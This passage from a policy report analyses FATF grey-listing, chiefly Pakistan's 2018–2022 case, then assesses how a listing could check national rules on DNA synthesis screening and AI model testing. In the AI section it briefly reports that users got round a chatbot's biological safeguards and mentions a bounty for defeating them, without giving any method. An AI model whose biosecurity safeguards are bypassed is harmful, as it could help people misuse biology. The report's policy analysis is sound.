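The FATF hasn't said what the "next steps" in its warning would be, but its rules allow it to put Vietnam on the black list. Banks everywhere would then have to make enhanced checks on payments for Vietnam's exports, worth roughly $400 billion a year. The Philippines and Thailand passed their laws on terrorist financing under a similar threat, so I expect Vietnam to speed up before the February 2027 plenary.

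### Iran and North Korea

Iran's cooperation with the FATF depended on what it could hope to gain. In January 2016 the nuclear deal with the United States and other powers lifted many of the sanctions on Iran, and its government wanted foreign banks to come back. That June Iran agreed to the FATF's action plan, and the FATF suspended its countermeasures. Iran then amended its laws on money laundering and terrorist financing.

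In May 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran and began to restore its sanctions. Iran's bills to join the two UN conventions stalled in the Expediency Council, a body that settles disputes between the parliament and its clerical overseers. The FATF brought the countermeasures back in full in February 2020.

Iran finally ratified both conventions in 2025, with the reservations that the FATF considers too broad. Its leaders have a strong reason to insist on these reservations, because full compliance would require Iran to treat support for its own allies as a crime. Iran has long supported armed groups such as Hezbollah and Hamas, and its law exempted groups it regards as fighting foreign occupation from the offence of terrorist financing.

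It would also bring Iran little in the short term. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, just as Iran was completing its ratifications. American rules forbid US banks to hold correspondent accounts for Iranian banks, and National Law Review notes that a country's FATF status doesn't override such restrictions. So Iran made some progress, but too little to satisfy the FATF, and the countermeasures stayed in force.

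North Korea has even less reason to comply. It became an observer at the Asia/Pacific Group in 2014, but little came of it. In June 2024 the FATF called for greater vigilance and renewed enforcement of the countermeasures, citing evidence that the country had become more connected to the financial system (Financial Institutions News, 2024). Listing has not changed North Korea's laws or completely isolated its finances.

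North Korea also gets much of its money through routes that a ban on correspondent accounts can't block. In February 2025, for example, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. A government that earns money this way would lose income if it enforced the FATF's standard.

### When a listing moves a government

These cases suggest that a listing changes what a government does, as well as its laws, when the country depends on foreign banks and expects a listing to threaten its access to them, its officials can carry out the reforms, and its leaders can accept the political consequences.

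| Country | Depends on foreign banks | Can carry out the reforms | Leaders will pay the price | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Heavily, as a financial centre | Yes | Mostly | Removed after 23 months |
| Vietnam | Yes, but its exporters have felt little harm | Probably | Unclear | On the grey list since June 2023, with a warning |
| Haiti | Yes, for remittances | No, because the state barely functions | Hard to tell | On the grey list since June 2021 |
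| Iran | Little, while other sanctions last | Yes | No | Countermeasures |
| North Korea | Barely | Probably | No | Countermeasures |

Dependence on foreign banks influences cooperation through what a country's leaders expect to lose or gain. Iran cooperated most when its leaders hoped foreign banks would return. Comparing Iran at different times is useful because its political system stayed the same while the prospect of the banks returning changed, although other things changed too, including the president in 2021.

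Pressure does less to improve a country's ability to comply than to improve the other conditions. A threat can make a finance minister hire investigators sooner, but it can't make Haiti's courts safe to work in. The 84 per cent figure is discouraging because most of the least developed countries would need money and trained people before a listing could change much there.

The political difficulty of reforms depends on whom they would hurt. The Emirati government could fine gold dealers fairly easily, but prosecuting a ruling family's friends or cutting off an allied militia is much harder. Myanmar's generals would have to act against scam compounds in areas where they rely on local armed groups. Pakistan's reforms are the best-known case of a government acting against groups it had long tolerated.

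The Democratic Republic of the Congo only partly fits this pattern. It completed its action plan in four years, although it is one of the least developed countries and has a war in its east. It does depend on foreign banks, because most of its bank deposits are in dollars. Perhaps its plan required steps that a small group of officials in the capital could take, or perhaps the FATF accepted less than it would have from a richer country.

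The three conditions come from the few cases they explain, so they need testing on others. They imply that Kuwait, which is rich, depends on its banks and has only three items left to complete, should leave the grey list fairly soon, and that Haiti will stay on it until it has a working government. If Haiti leaves first, either the conditions are wrong or the FATF has started removing countries for reasons other than results.

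## Pakistan on the grey list, 2018 to 2022

Pakistan depends on foreign banks to bring in its migrants' earnings, and it has working courts and a large police force. In 2018 outsiders mainly doubted whether its leaders would act against armed groups they had long tolerated, partly as a weapon against India. Pakistan had to prosecute the founders of some of those groups to get off the grey list. Its government called the listing political from the start, and in 2021 India's foreign minister made a remark that seemed to confirm this.

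### The earlier listings

The FATF first warned banks about Pakistan in 2008. Pakistan agreed to an action plan in 2010, but made so little progress that the FATF moved it to the more serious list in February 2012. After parliament tightened the law on terrorist financing, the FATF moved Pakistan back to the grey list in June 2014 and took it off in February 2015. Newspapers usually shorten this to "on the grey list from 2012 to 2015".

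The main concern was Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, an armed group that fights Indian rule in Kashmir. According to Law360 (2018), India and the US Treasury hold him responsible for the November 2008 Mumbai attacks, in which gunmen killed 164 people. Pakistan had banned Lashkar, but Saeed kept working openly through a charity, Jamaat-ud-Dawa, and its relief arm, the Falah-i-Insaniyat Foundation.

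In 2015 Pakistan promised to act against all three organisations. Officials said they finished some of that work only about two months before the FATF plenary of February 2018, more than two years after the promise (Rana, 2018, *Pakistan to go on FATF terror financing list in June*).

### The plenary of February 2018

On 1 January 2018 President Trump accused Pakistan of giving the United States nothing but lies, and within days his government suspended most security aid. Later that month the United States proposed putting Pakistan back on the grey list, with the support of Britain, France and Germany. The four countries told the FATF that Pakistan had suitable laws but applied them badly, according to The Hindu, an Indian newspaper.

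Pakistan lobbied hard before the meeting. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the president issued an ordinance that added everyone on the UN's terrorism lists to the national list of banned people and groups. The government also announced that it would send troops to Saudi Arabia, partly to win the Gulf Cooperation Council's support. Saudi Arabia was not yet a full member of the FATF and took part through the council, which was a full member.

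The FATF's review group discussed the proposal on Tuesday 20 February. China, Türkiye and the Gulf states objected. Rana's sources say that Japan wanted a decision based on evidence, and that China advised Pakistan to agree on measures it would take over the next three months. Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's foreign minister, then announced on Twitter that his country had won a three-month pause.

On Thursday the United States got the matter discussed again. This time China and Saudi Arabia kept quiet, and only Türkiye still opposed the listing. The Hindu's sources say American diplomats had lobbied Saudi Arabia and German diplomats the other Gulf states, while India had spoken to Russia. They also say nobody objected when the chair finally asked for objections, so Türkiye had either given way by then or made its objection earlier in the day.

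China's reason for changing its position is uncertain. The Hindu's sources suggested that China wanted to look responsible because it was about to take a senior post at the FATF. The Wire's *Explained* notes that India publicly congratulated China on the post a few days later. This made some people suspect a deal, but the message is weak evidence of one.

Pakistani officials also told Rana that an American delegate had hurried over to the Gulf representative's seat to stop him speaking. The officials were angry and spoke anonymously, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their account. But the proposal failed on Tuesday and succeeded on Thursday, and Pakistan's laws hadn't changed in between, so the lobbying must have decided the outcome.

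Pakistan's foreign ministry complained that the "nomination" procedure was new and broke the FATF's rules, but the FATF's published criteria let a member nominate a country. Pakistan's complaint about timing was stronger. The Asia/Pacific Group (APG), its regional body, was already preparing to evaluate the country, and the assessors were due to visit that October. If the FATF had waited for the evaluation and then allowed the usual year of grace, it probably couldn't have listed Pakistan before late 2020.

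Critics also pointed to Marshall Billingslea, an American Treasury official who became president of the FATF on 1 July 2018, two days after it published Pakistan's name. ISAS (2018), from a South Asia institute in Singapore, cites a Dawn article that raised his presidency and argued that the listing was part of the larger story of US–Pakistan relations. An Argentine was president during both plenaries, but Billingslea was vice-president then, and American influence didn't depend on the title.

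### The 27 items

The first action plan had 27 items and dealt almost entirely with terrorist financing. FATF's *Improving Global AML/CFT Compliance* (2018) groups them into ten areas. Pakistan had to, among other things:

- find and punish illegal money dealers,
- catch couriers carrying cash across its borders,
- investigate and prosecute people on the UN's terrorism lists, and those working for them, with sentences heavy enough to deter others,
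- freeze the money and property of everyone listed under Security Council Resolution 1267, which covers al-Qaeda and groups linked to it, or banned under Resolution 1373, and
- take schools, clinics and other facilities away from listed groups.

The task in nine of the ten areas begins with the word "demonstrating", so a new law wasn't enough. Pakistan had to show cases, fines and frozen accounts.

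| Plenary | Items done or largely done | What the FATF asked for next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 5 of 27 | Finish by February 2020 |
| February 2020 | 14 of 27 | Finish by June 2020 |
| October 2020 | 21 of 27 | Finish by February 2021 |
| February 2021 | 24 of 27 | Finish before June 2021 |
| June 2021 | 26 of 27 | Finish the last item and start a second plan of 7 items |
| October 2021 | 30 of 34 | Finish the remaining 4 |
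| March 2022 | 32 of 34 | Finish the remaining 2 |
| June 2022 | 34 of 34 | Receive an on-site visit |

Pakistan started slowly, missing deadlines in January, May and October 2019, The Jerusalem Post reported. After 16 months it had largely finished only five items. The FATF then warned that without significant progress by February 2020 it "will take action", according to the German broadcaster DW. This was widely taken to mean the black list. Xiangmin Liu of China, the FATF president, delivered the warning and told reporters that Pakistan needed to do more, and faster.

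Four months later, Business Recorder's *Country asked to complete action plan by June 30* gave the count as 14. Pakistan had presumably done some of the work on those nine items before the warning, so the jump overstates the progress made in those four months. Even so, the pattern resembles that in the Philippines and Thailand, where governments also moved fastest when the FATF threatened something worse than the grey list. Pakistan had been grey-listed before, and ministers had said publicly in 2018 that it did little harm.

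No count exists for June 2020 because the FATF paused most of its reviews during the pandemic.

### The laws of 2020

Pakistan's parliament passed more than a dozen bills related to the FATF in 2020. One let Pakistan help foreign prosecutors in criminal cases, and others raised the penalties for breaking UN sanctions and strengthened the law on money laundering. FATF (2020) credited Pakistan with amending its Anti-Terrorism Act to give the authorities more power to impose sanctions.

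In August 2020 the opposition used its majority in the Senate to reject two of the bills from Imran Khan's government, one on money laundering and one on religious endowments in the capital. The endowments bill would require managers of mosque land and other charitable property to register it and account for the money. Clerics disliked that bill, and opposition leaders feared that the government would use the new money laundering powers against them. Khan accused them of blocking the bills to escape corruption cases.

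The government then called a joint sitting of both houses, where it could win, and passed the bills on 16 September, five weeks before the FATF's October plenary. The deadline probably helped Khan get controversial laws through, and it left parliament little time to examine them.

By October 2020 Pakistan had largely put the necessary laws and systems in place, and the outstanding items mostly concerned prosecutions, according to Dawn's *FATF says good, but not good enough*. Pakistan took another 20 months to complete those items.

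### The prosecutions

Police arrested Hafiz Saeed in July 2019. In February 2020, a week before the plenary at which Pakistan risked the black list, a court in Lahore convicted him of financing terrorism and gave him five and a half years in prison. Courts later convicted him several more times, and in April 2022 one sentenced him to 31 years.

In January 2021, a month before another plenary, a court sentenced Zaki-ur-Rehman Lakhvi, Lashkar's operations chief, to five years. India accuses him of helping to plan the Mumbai attacks, but the court convicted him of running a clinic that raised money for the group.

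Sajid Mir, whom the United States accuses of directing the Mumbai gunmen by telephone, was harder to deal with. Pakistani officials had claimed he was dead, and Western governments wanted proof. In June 2022, news came out that a Pakistani court had sentenced him to more than 15 years in prison for financing terrorism.

After June 2021, the only item left from the first plan concerned people like Mir. It required Pakistan to show that investigations and prosecutions "target senior leaders and commanders" of groups on the UN lists. By the June 2022 plenary, FATF accepted that they did, in a statement quoted by The Friday Times (2022).

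The published item doesn't name anyone or specify how many leaders are enough. This left members room to argue, and some might have set the bar higher for Pakistan than for a friendly country, or set it too low. Masood Azhar leads Jaish-e-Mohammed, the group that claimed a suicide bombing which killed 40 Indian police at Pulwama in February 2019. The UN listed him that May, after China stopped blocking the listing, so he fit the item's description. Pakistan has said he is in Afghanistan, and no Pakistani court had tried him when the FATF marked the item complete.

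The timing of the trials shows that the pressure worked on Pakistan's government, at least for a while, but not that the government had turned against the groups. A government that only wanted to satisfy the assessors would probably also have scheduled its trials just before the plenaries.

### The second plan and removal

The APG published its evaluation of Pakistan in October 2019. In June 2021, when one item of its first plan was still unfinished, Pakistan agreed to a second plan of seven items, mostly about money laundering. They included supervising estate agents and other businesses outside banking, punishing companies that hid their owners, and bringing more money laundering cases.

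The second plan came 20 months after the evaluation, the same gap as Kuwait's. This timing was normal, though many Pakistanis felt that the FATF had unfairly changed its demands. Even if the United States had never nominated Pakistan, the evaluation would probably have put it on the grey list at about this point.

According to a June 2021 report in Dawn, Pakistani minister Hammad Azhar promised to finish the new plan in 12 months, when most countries take two years. Pakistan kept to that schedule, largely finishing four of the seven items by October 2021. SATP, an Indian website on terrorism in South Asia, quoted the FATF president as calling this good progress.

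In June 2022 the FATF found all 34 items largely complete, but Pakistan had to pass an on-site visit before it could leave the list, which disappointed people there (Arab News' *Pakistan stays on FATF 'grey list,' onsite inspection planned later this year*). A team visited in August. On 21 October 2022 the FATF announced that Pakistan had met the commitments in both plans, the second ahead of its deadlines, and removed it from the list after 52 months (FATF 2022).

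### India, China, Türkiye and Malaysia

India supported and lobbied for the 2018 nomination, though it did not sign it. It also co-chaired the FATF's Joint Group for Asia and the Pacific, which reviewed Pakistan's progress. Pakistan objected to being judged by a country it had fought in several wars.

On 18 July 2021, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke at a training session on the Modi government's foreign policy. ARY News' *Indian FM says Modi govt ensured Pakistan is retained* (2021), citing Indian media, quotes him as saying, "Due to us, Pakistan is under the lens of FATF". He added that Pakistan had been kept on the grey list.

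Pakistan's foreign ministry said the next day that this proved its long-standing complaint about India's "negative role" (Dawn's *India's admission on FATF politicisation vindicates Pakistan's stance* (2021)). It questioned whether India was fit to co-chair the group and said it might take the matter to the FATF president, according to The Express Tribune (2021). The FATF didn't remove India as co-chair.

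Jaishankar was speaking to members of his own party, and politicians often take credit for things that would have happened anyway. India could have delayed Pakistan's exit, because a country stays on the grey list when members can't agree to remove it. But in July 2021 the FATF still had a published reason to keep Pakistan there, and Mir's conviction was almost a year away. Once that reason was gone, India did not block the removal. Pakistan's embassy in Paris described the decision as unanimous. India's foreign ministry then claimed that the FATF's scrutiny had forced Pakistan to act against well-known terrorists.

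Support from other countries probably did more to affect the outcome. In February 2020, when Pakistan had missed every deadline, Small Wars Journal reported that support from China, Malaysia, Türkiye and Saudi Arabia had kept it off the black list. Pakistan's finance adviser, Abdul Hafeez Shaikh, thanked China for its "massive support" at FATF meetings. Because FATF decides by consensus, a few members could have blocked Pakistan's blacklisting.

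But the FATF often lets deadlines slip, and it might have spared Pakistan without any lobbying. At the same plenary it reimposed full countermeasures on Iran, whose reforms had stalled, while Pakistan had just gone from 5 completed items to 14. Friendly members also couldn't shorten Pakistan's time on the grey list. China, Malaysia and Türkiye all belonged to the FATF when Pakistan completed the 26 items, and Pakistan still waited another 16 months. Türkiye couldn't keep itself off the grey list either, and the FATF added it in October 2021.

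### Whether the gaps were real

The best evidence about the gaps comes from the APG's evaluation. Its six assessors came from Britain, China, Indonesia, the Maldives, Türkiye and the United States, so the team included officials from two of Pakistan's defenders and none from India.

| Measure | Threshold for a review at the time | Pakistan, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak technical ratings, out of 40 | 20 | 30 |
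| Low effectiveness, out of 11 outcomes | 6 | 10 |

Pakistan was far past both thresholds. It got the top rating on only one Recommendation, and it was rated low on ten outcomes and moderate on the other. A biased assessor might have lowered a few ratings, but could hardly have given an adequate system ten low ones. The evaluation covered money laundering as well as terrorist financing, and much of it described a state that was simply weak at policing financial crime.

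In 2018, Pakistani officials conceded to Rana that courts were convicting terrorists without fining them for terrorist financing, and called this the only weak area. The Hindu reported that in the week of the February plenary, Saeed held a rally and a Pakistani province decided to fund seminaries linked to the Haqqani network, an Afghan group that had killed many American soldiers. Western diplomats said both had hurt Pakistan's case.

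Pakistan's laws and rules improved greatly, and by August 2022 the APG rated them compliant or largely compliant with 38 of the FATF's 40 recommendations. Pakistan's effectiveness ratings still date from 2019, so the next full evaluation will be the best check on whether the prosecutions continued.

The FATF said in October 2020 that it was applying the same rules to Pakistan as to everyone else (Haider 2020, *FATF keeps Pakistan in grey list till Feb 2021*). Other countries' histories mostly support this. According to the FATF, Nicaragua had one area left to fix in October 2021, and it stayed on the list for another year. Panama was on the list from June 2019 to October 2023, which is 52 months, the same length of time as Pakistan. Botswana joined the list four months after Pakistan and left a year earlier, but its plan was much shorter.

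### What the listing cost Pakistan

Pakistani ministers have given very different accounts of the cost of being listed. In February 2018 Miftah Ismail, who ran economic policy, played the listing down, pointing out that Pakistan had signed IMF agreements and sold government bonds during its previous time on the list. A Dawn report that month likewise said the grey list only made foreign banks do more checks, which raised the cost of many transactions. In 2019 the next government's foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, said that staying on the list could cost Pakistan $10 billion a year. He made the claim while complaining about Indian lobbying, and he doesn't seem to have published a calculation.

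The best-known estimate, from a 2021 paper by the economist Naafey Sardar for the Islamabad think tank Tabadlab, is that the three listings between 2008 and 2019 cost Pakistan a total of about $38 billion in output. Most of the loss came from lower spending by households and the government, and the rest from lower exports and foreign investment.

If banks were punishing Pakistan, one would expect most of the loss in foreign lending, investment and trade, with household spending falling later and by less. It is therefore odd to find the damage in household and government spending, which fall first when a government cuts its budget and raises interest rates.

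In 2018 and 2019, Pakistan was short of foreign currency and turned to the IMF. The rupee lost about a quarter of its value in a year, and the central bank more than doubled its interest rate. Pakistan also took IMF rescue loans in 2008 and 2013, during or just after the FATF's earlier warnings. An estimate of what listing cost a single country has no comparison group, so it has to assume how the economy would have grown without the listing. If that assumption leaves out the three currency crises, the estimate will wrongly attribute much of their cost to the FATF.

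The studies of many countries give a rough check. Pakistan's output was then roughly $300 billion a year, or $75 billion a quarter.

- **Lagarda and Verastegui's range:** inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly output, or about $1 billion to $2 billion a quarter.
- **The IMF working paper's estimate:** inflows fall by 7.55 per cent, or about $5.7 billion a quarter. This is about twice what foreign companies directly invested in Pakistan in the whole year before the listing, so it isn't plausible unless lending also collapsed.

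Even the lower range applies to the quarters around a listing. Over a year it would come to $4 billion to $8 billion in lost inflows and much less in lost output, so Qureshi's figure of $10 billion a year looks too high.

Remittances point the same way. The money Pakistanis abroad sent home through banks rose from about $20 billion in the year to June 2018 to about $31 billion in the year to June 2022, while the country was on the grey list. The pandemic explains part of the rise, because people who couldn't fly couldn't carry cash home. The action plan may explain some of it too, because when police close an illegal money dealer, his customers may switch to a bank, and their payments then appear in the statistics.

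Pakistani importers and banks still had to pay for extra checks because of the listing. The IMF also made progress on the action plan part of its 2019 loan programme, so a failure could have delayed money Pakistan badly needed. But Pakistan seems to have reformed more to avoid further harm, such as a black-listing or a stalled loan, than because of losses it had already suffered.

### Calls to list Pakistan again

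On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, bombed sites there in May, and began calling for Pakistan's return to the grey list. Pakistan denied any part in the attack.

That June the FATF condemned the attack and said it "could not occur without money" and ways of moving it, but it didn't name Pakistan (Business Today, 2025). In October 2025 its president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, told reporters that coming off the grey list didn't make a country bullet-proof against terrorist financing.

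In 2026 India prepared a bigger push to return Pakistan to the grey list. Its evidence included videos that allegedly show senior Pakistani officers at the funerals of militants killed in the Indian strikes (Outlook India's *India Likely to Push for Pakistan's Return to FATF Grey List*). On 6 July Indian investigators charged Hafiz Saeed with planning the Pahalgam attack and directing the gunmen, according to DNA's *Will Pakistan return to FATF Grey List?* (2026).

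Saeed has officially been in a Pakistani prison since 2019. If the charge is true, the convictions that helped Pakistan get off the grey list didn't stop him from running his group, and the FATF accepted results that were partly for show. But no court has tested the charge, and the government that brought it has an obvious interest in making it.

Before the October 2026 plenary, Indian diplomats asked other governments for support, focusing on Masood Azhar (Nanjappa, *India to sharpen offensive against Pak at FATF*, 2026). India raised Azhar at the meeting. Thomson nonetheless said Pakistan was taking measures against terrorist financing (Hindustan Times, *FATF chief*, 2026), and the plenary added no country to the list. It isn't public whether India made a formal nomination or only complained. As of December 2026, Pakistan is on neither list, and the next plenary is in February 2027.

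Zee News' *Will Pakistan return to the FATF Grey List?* (2026) points out that Aggarwal, the FATF's Indian vice-president, has no power to list anyone. India's bigger problem is that it lacks the American support it had in 2018. Pakistan has worked to improve its relations with the Trump administration, and China would probably object again. Without American support, India may not get the members to examine the evidence against Pakistan, whether it is stronger or weaker than in 2018.

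### Three readings of the case

The FATF's treatment of Pakistan after June 2018 can reasonably be read as fair. It asked Pakistan to fix serious problems, counted its progress in public and removed it from the list when it had finished. That reading doesn't fit February 2018, when members rejected a listing on Tuesday and accepted it on Thursday, before assessors had visited the country.

Pakistan's government has generally seen the listing as unfair, with rivals keeping it on the list whatever it did. Jaishankar's claim, India's role as co-chair and the more than a year spent on one vague item all support this view. But that item concerned real people whom Pakistan had not acted against, the second plan came on the normal schedule, and India didn't block Pakistan's removal. The number of completed items also rose at every plenary for which a count exists, whether relations with Washington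 were good or bad.

The evidence better fits a third explanation, that the process was fair but was started for political reasons. The United States and its allies chose the timing, and the 2019 ratings show that Pakistan would have failed an ordinary review. If so, politics added about three years to Pakistan's time on the list, from June 2018 to June 2021, and the rest was the ordinary result of its weak system.

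This is still a serious criticism of the FATF, because a process that judges each country fairly can still be unfair in which countries it selects. Sahar Khan, then a researcher at the Cato Institute in Washington, objected in 2018 that listing Pakistan did nothing about terrorist financing from Saudi Arabia, which nobody had nominated. Pakistan's position in 2026 illustrates a similar problem in the other direction. Its effectiveness ratings haven't changed since 2019, and the biggest change has been in its relationship with the country that nominated it.

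Records of the Joint Group's 2021 meetings, which the FATF keeps confidential, could overturn this reading. The charge of an unfair process would be much stronger if they showed that most of the experts thought Pakistan had finished the last item and only India disagreed.

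## What rules on AI and biology a list could check

Pakistan's first action plan was easiest to judge where assessors could count results, and hardest to judge on the vague item about senior leaders. A list of countries that fall short on AI or biology would need a written standard of what a government must do, and evidence that a visiting team can examine in two or three weeks.

Four proposed obligations are concrete enough to test in this way. Governments could make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, make AI developers test their general-purpose models for biological misuse, control specialised AI tools for designing biological molecules, or make cloud computing companies check their customers.

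### Why AI-assisted biology might need rules

A biologist can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence, or print short stretches on a benchtop machine. A chatbot could help a malicious customer without training by explaining laboratory methods, and a biological design tool, an AI model trained on DNA or protein data, might propose a harmful sequence that doesn't exist in nature. Either way, somebody still has to make the DNA and get it to work, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

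The best test of whether chatbots help novices do laboratory biology found no significant benefit. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices attempting a series of laboratory tasks. Half could use leading chatbots and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the chatbot group and 7 per cent of the others finished the core tasks, or four or five people in each group. With so few finishers the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the chatbot group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

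SecureBio and RAND, two American research organisations, later reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This makes the result less reassuring than it looks, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and better models can stop giving wrong advice, even if they can't easily supply hands-on skill.

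The Congressional Research Service reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has warned that current screening tools might not detect new sequences designed by AI. It also reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, disclosed that some users had got round its biological safeguards. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic didn't claim that they meant any harm, so the episode shows that safeguards can fail but is weak evidence of how close anyone is to an attack.

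### The rules now in place

| Obligation | United States | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Binds recipients of federal life-science funding | Proposed, not yet law | Voluntary guidance | No known legal duty |
| Testing of general-purpose AI models | No federal law; California regulates the largest developers | Binds developers of the largest models | Voluntary testing | Security assessments for public chatbots, mainly about content |
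| Controls on biological design tools | No specific rule | Mostly outside the rules for general-purpose models | No known rule | No known rule |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Order of 2023, since revoked | No known rule | No known rule | Real-name registration for many online services, for other purposes |

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A DNA supplier that screens its orders compares each one with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A bank does much the same when it checks a payment and then the person behind it.

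Many suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members supply most of the world market, has a common protocol for checking sequences and customers. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) lists member companies with headquarters in seven countries, including China. It also reports that the consortium had no full-time staff and that no country then legally required screening. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" and says a supplier that skips the checks may win the order.

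The cost of software is no longer a good excuse for not screening orders. Wheeler and colleagues describe the Common Mechanism, a free screening program that belongs to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), launched in Geneva in 2024. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) mentions two other free tools. Staff still have to follow up the orders that a program flags, which costs more than running the program.

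The strongest rule so far is American. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money, in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The policy that replaced it on 5 November 2026 adds outside checks. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties:

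- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through a screening program that NIST has verified.
- They must also check who their customers are, tell the authorities about flagged orders, and hold on to their records for eight years or more.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified program hasn't authorised.
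- NIST will test both the programs and the suppliers by trying to get things past them.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Private laboratories and companies without federal money can still buy from anyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part.

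Congress could extend the duty to every supplier. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill that would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the bill also provides for audits. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA companies signed an open letter asking for such a law (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The AI companies gave up little by signing, since the duty would fall on the DNA makers. The DNA makers' support is more significant, because many of them already pay for screening and lose orders to rivals that don't.

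The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* says the proposal includes new biosecurity safeguards. A committee of Austria's parliament was still debating it in October 2026, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024.

### What an assessor could see at a DNA company

Screening DNA synthesis orders suits the FATF's method fairly well. To judge technical compliance, assessors could check whether the law covers every supplier and includes benchtop machines, and whether a regulator can punish violations. To judge effectiveness, they could ask for records of flagged orders and what staff did about them, and interview suppliers without officials in the room.

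Assessors could also send test orders, which would give better evidence than anything the FATF has on banks. Suppose they send a company 30 orders that it ought to flag, and it flags them all. If the company missed one order in ten, it would flag all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 30), so the assessors could be fairly confident that it misses fewer than that. To be as confident that it misses fewer than one in a hundred, they would need about 300 orders without a miss.

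Everyone would first have to agree on what a company should flag. Experts agree most readily about sequences from pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate, which is why Wheeler and colleagues built the Common Mechanism's first database from those alone. Wheeler and colleagues found no established practice for sequences that come from a regulated bacterium but have no known function, and left each company to decide how far to investigate. They expected very few such orders. NIST will keep the list of sequences of concern under the American policy. Other governments may not accept an American agency's list, so an international standard would probably have to start with the regulated pathogens and add to them slowly.

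A common set of test sequences would also help. NIST has produced one, and Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* compares how different screening programs handle it.

Percentages could mislead assessors, however. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post for the non-profit Sentinel Bio, aim for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. A country where 17 of 20 suppliers screened would meet this target, and an assessor used to the FATF's scale might call it largely compliant. But the other three could fill any order. The harm from dirty money is roughly proportional to the amount that gets through, whereas one dangerous order could be enough to cause a disaster, so the rating should depend heavily on the worst supplier.

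Monrad and colleagues also want policies to preserve "strategic ambiguity", meaning that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. A public list conflicts with this aim. The FATF publishes each country's weaknesses in detail, which does limited harm because launderers want their money to end up somewhere respectable and payments from listed countries attract attention. But an equally detailed report on countries' controls over DNA orders would be very useful to someone looking for a careless supplier.

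A listing body could publish a country's overall rating and keep its findings about companies confidential. It could also give the government a year to fix the problem before naming the country. Neither would help much if the country had only one supplier.

### Testing general-purpose AI models

The EU has the clearest binding rule. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, starts at 10^26 operations and covers catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only if the developers agree.

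Few other governments have gone as far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries, leaving out the United States and China. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it lists were in binding law, and none of the countries studied outside the EU required developers to test their models. Nearly all the official bodies that evaluate models had no power to act on their findings.

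Companies fill some of the gap with their own rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that covers biological and other risks, and it has offered up to $50,000 to people who can defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards. An assessor could check a company's conduct against its framework, but the company can rewrite the framework at any time.

Assessors could easily check whether a country has a law and a regulator with enough qualified staff, but they would struggle to judge results because there is no agreed standard for how well a model must resist misuse. If testers got dangerous advice out of a model in 3 of 1,000 attempts, one assessor might rate effectiveness as substantial and another as low.

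AI also changes faster than the FATF evaluates countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continued through a six-year round of evaluations, that computing power would grow about 4,000-fold. A computing threshold that covered only a few leading models for the first country evaluated might cover hundreds for the last.

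Most countries would also have no developers to inspect. American and Chinese companies build nearly all the most capable models, so an assessor in Nairobi could read Kenya's law but would find no developer that had to follow it. A standard for such countries would have to cover how firms there use models, which has less to do with biological weapons.

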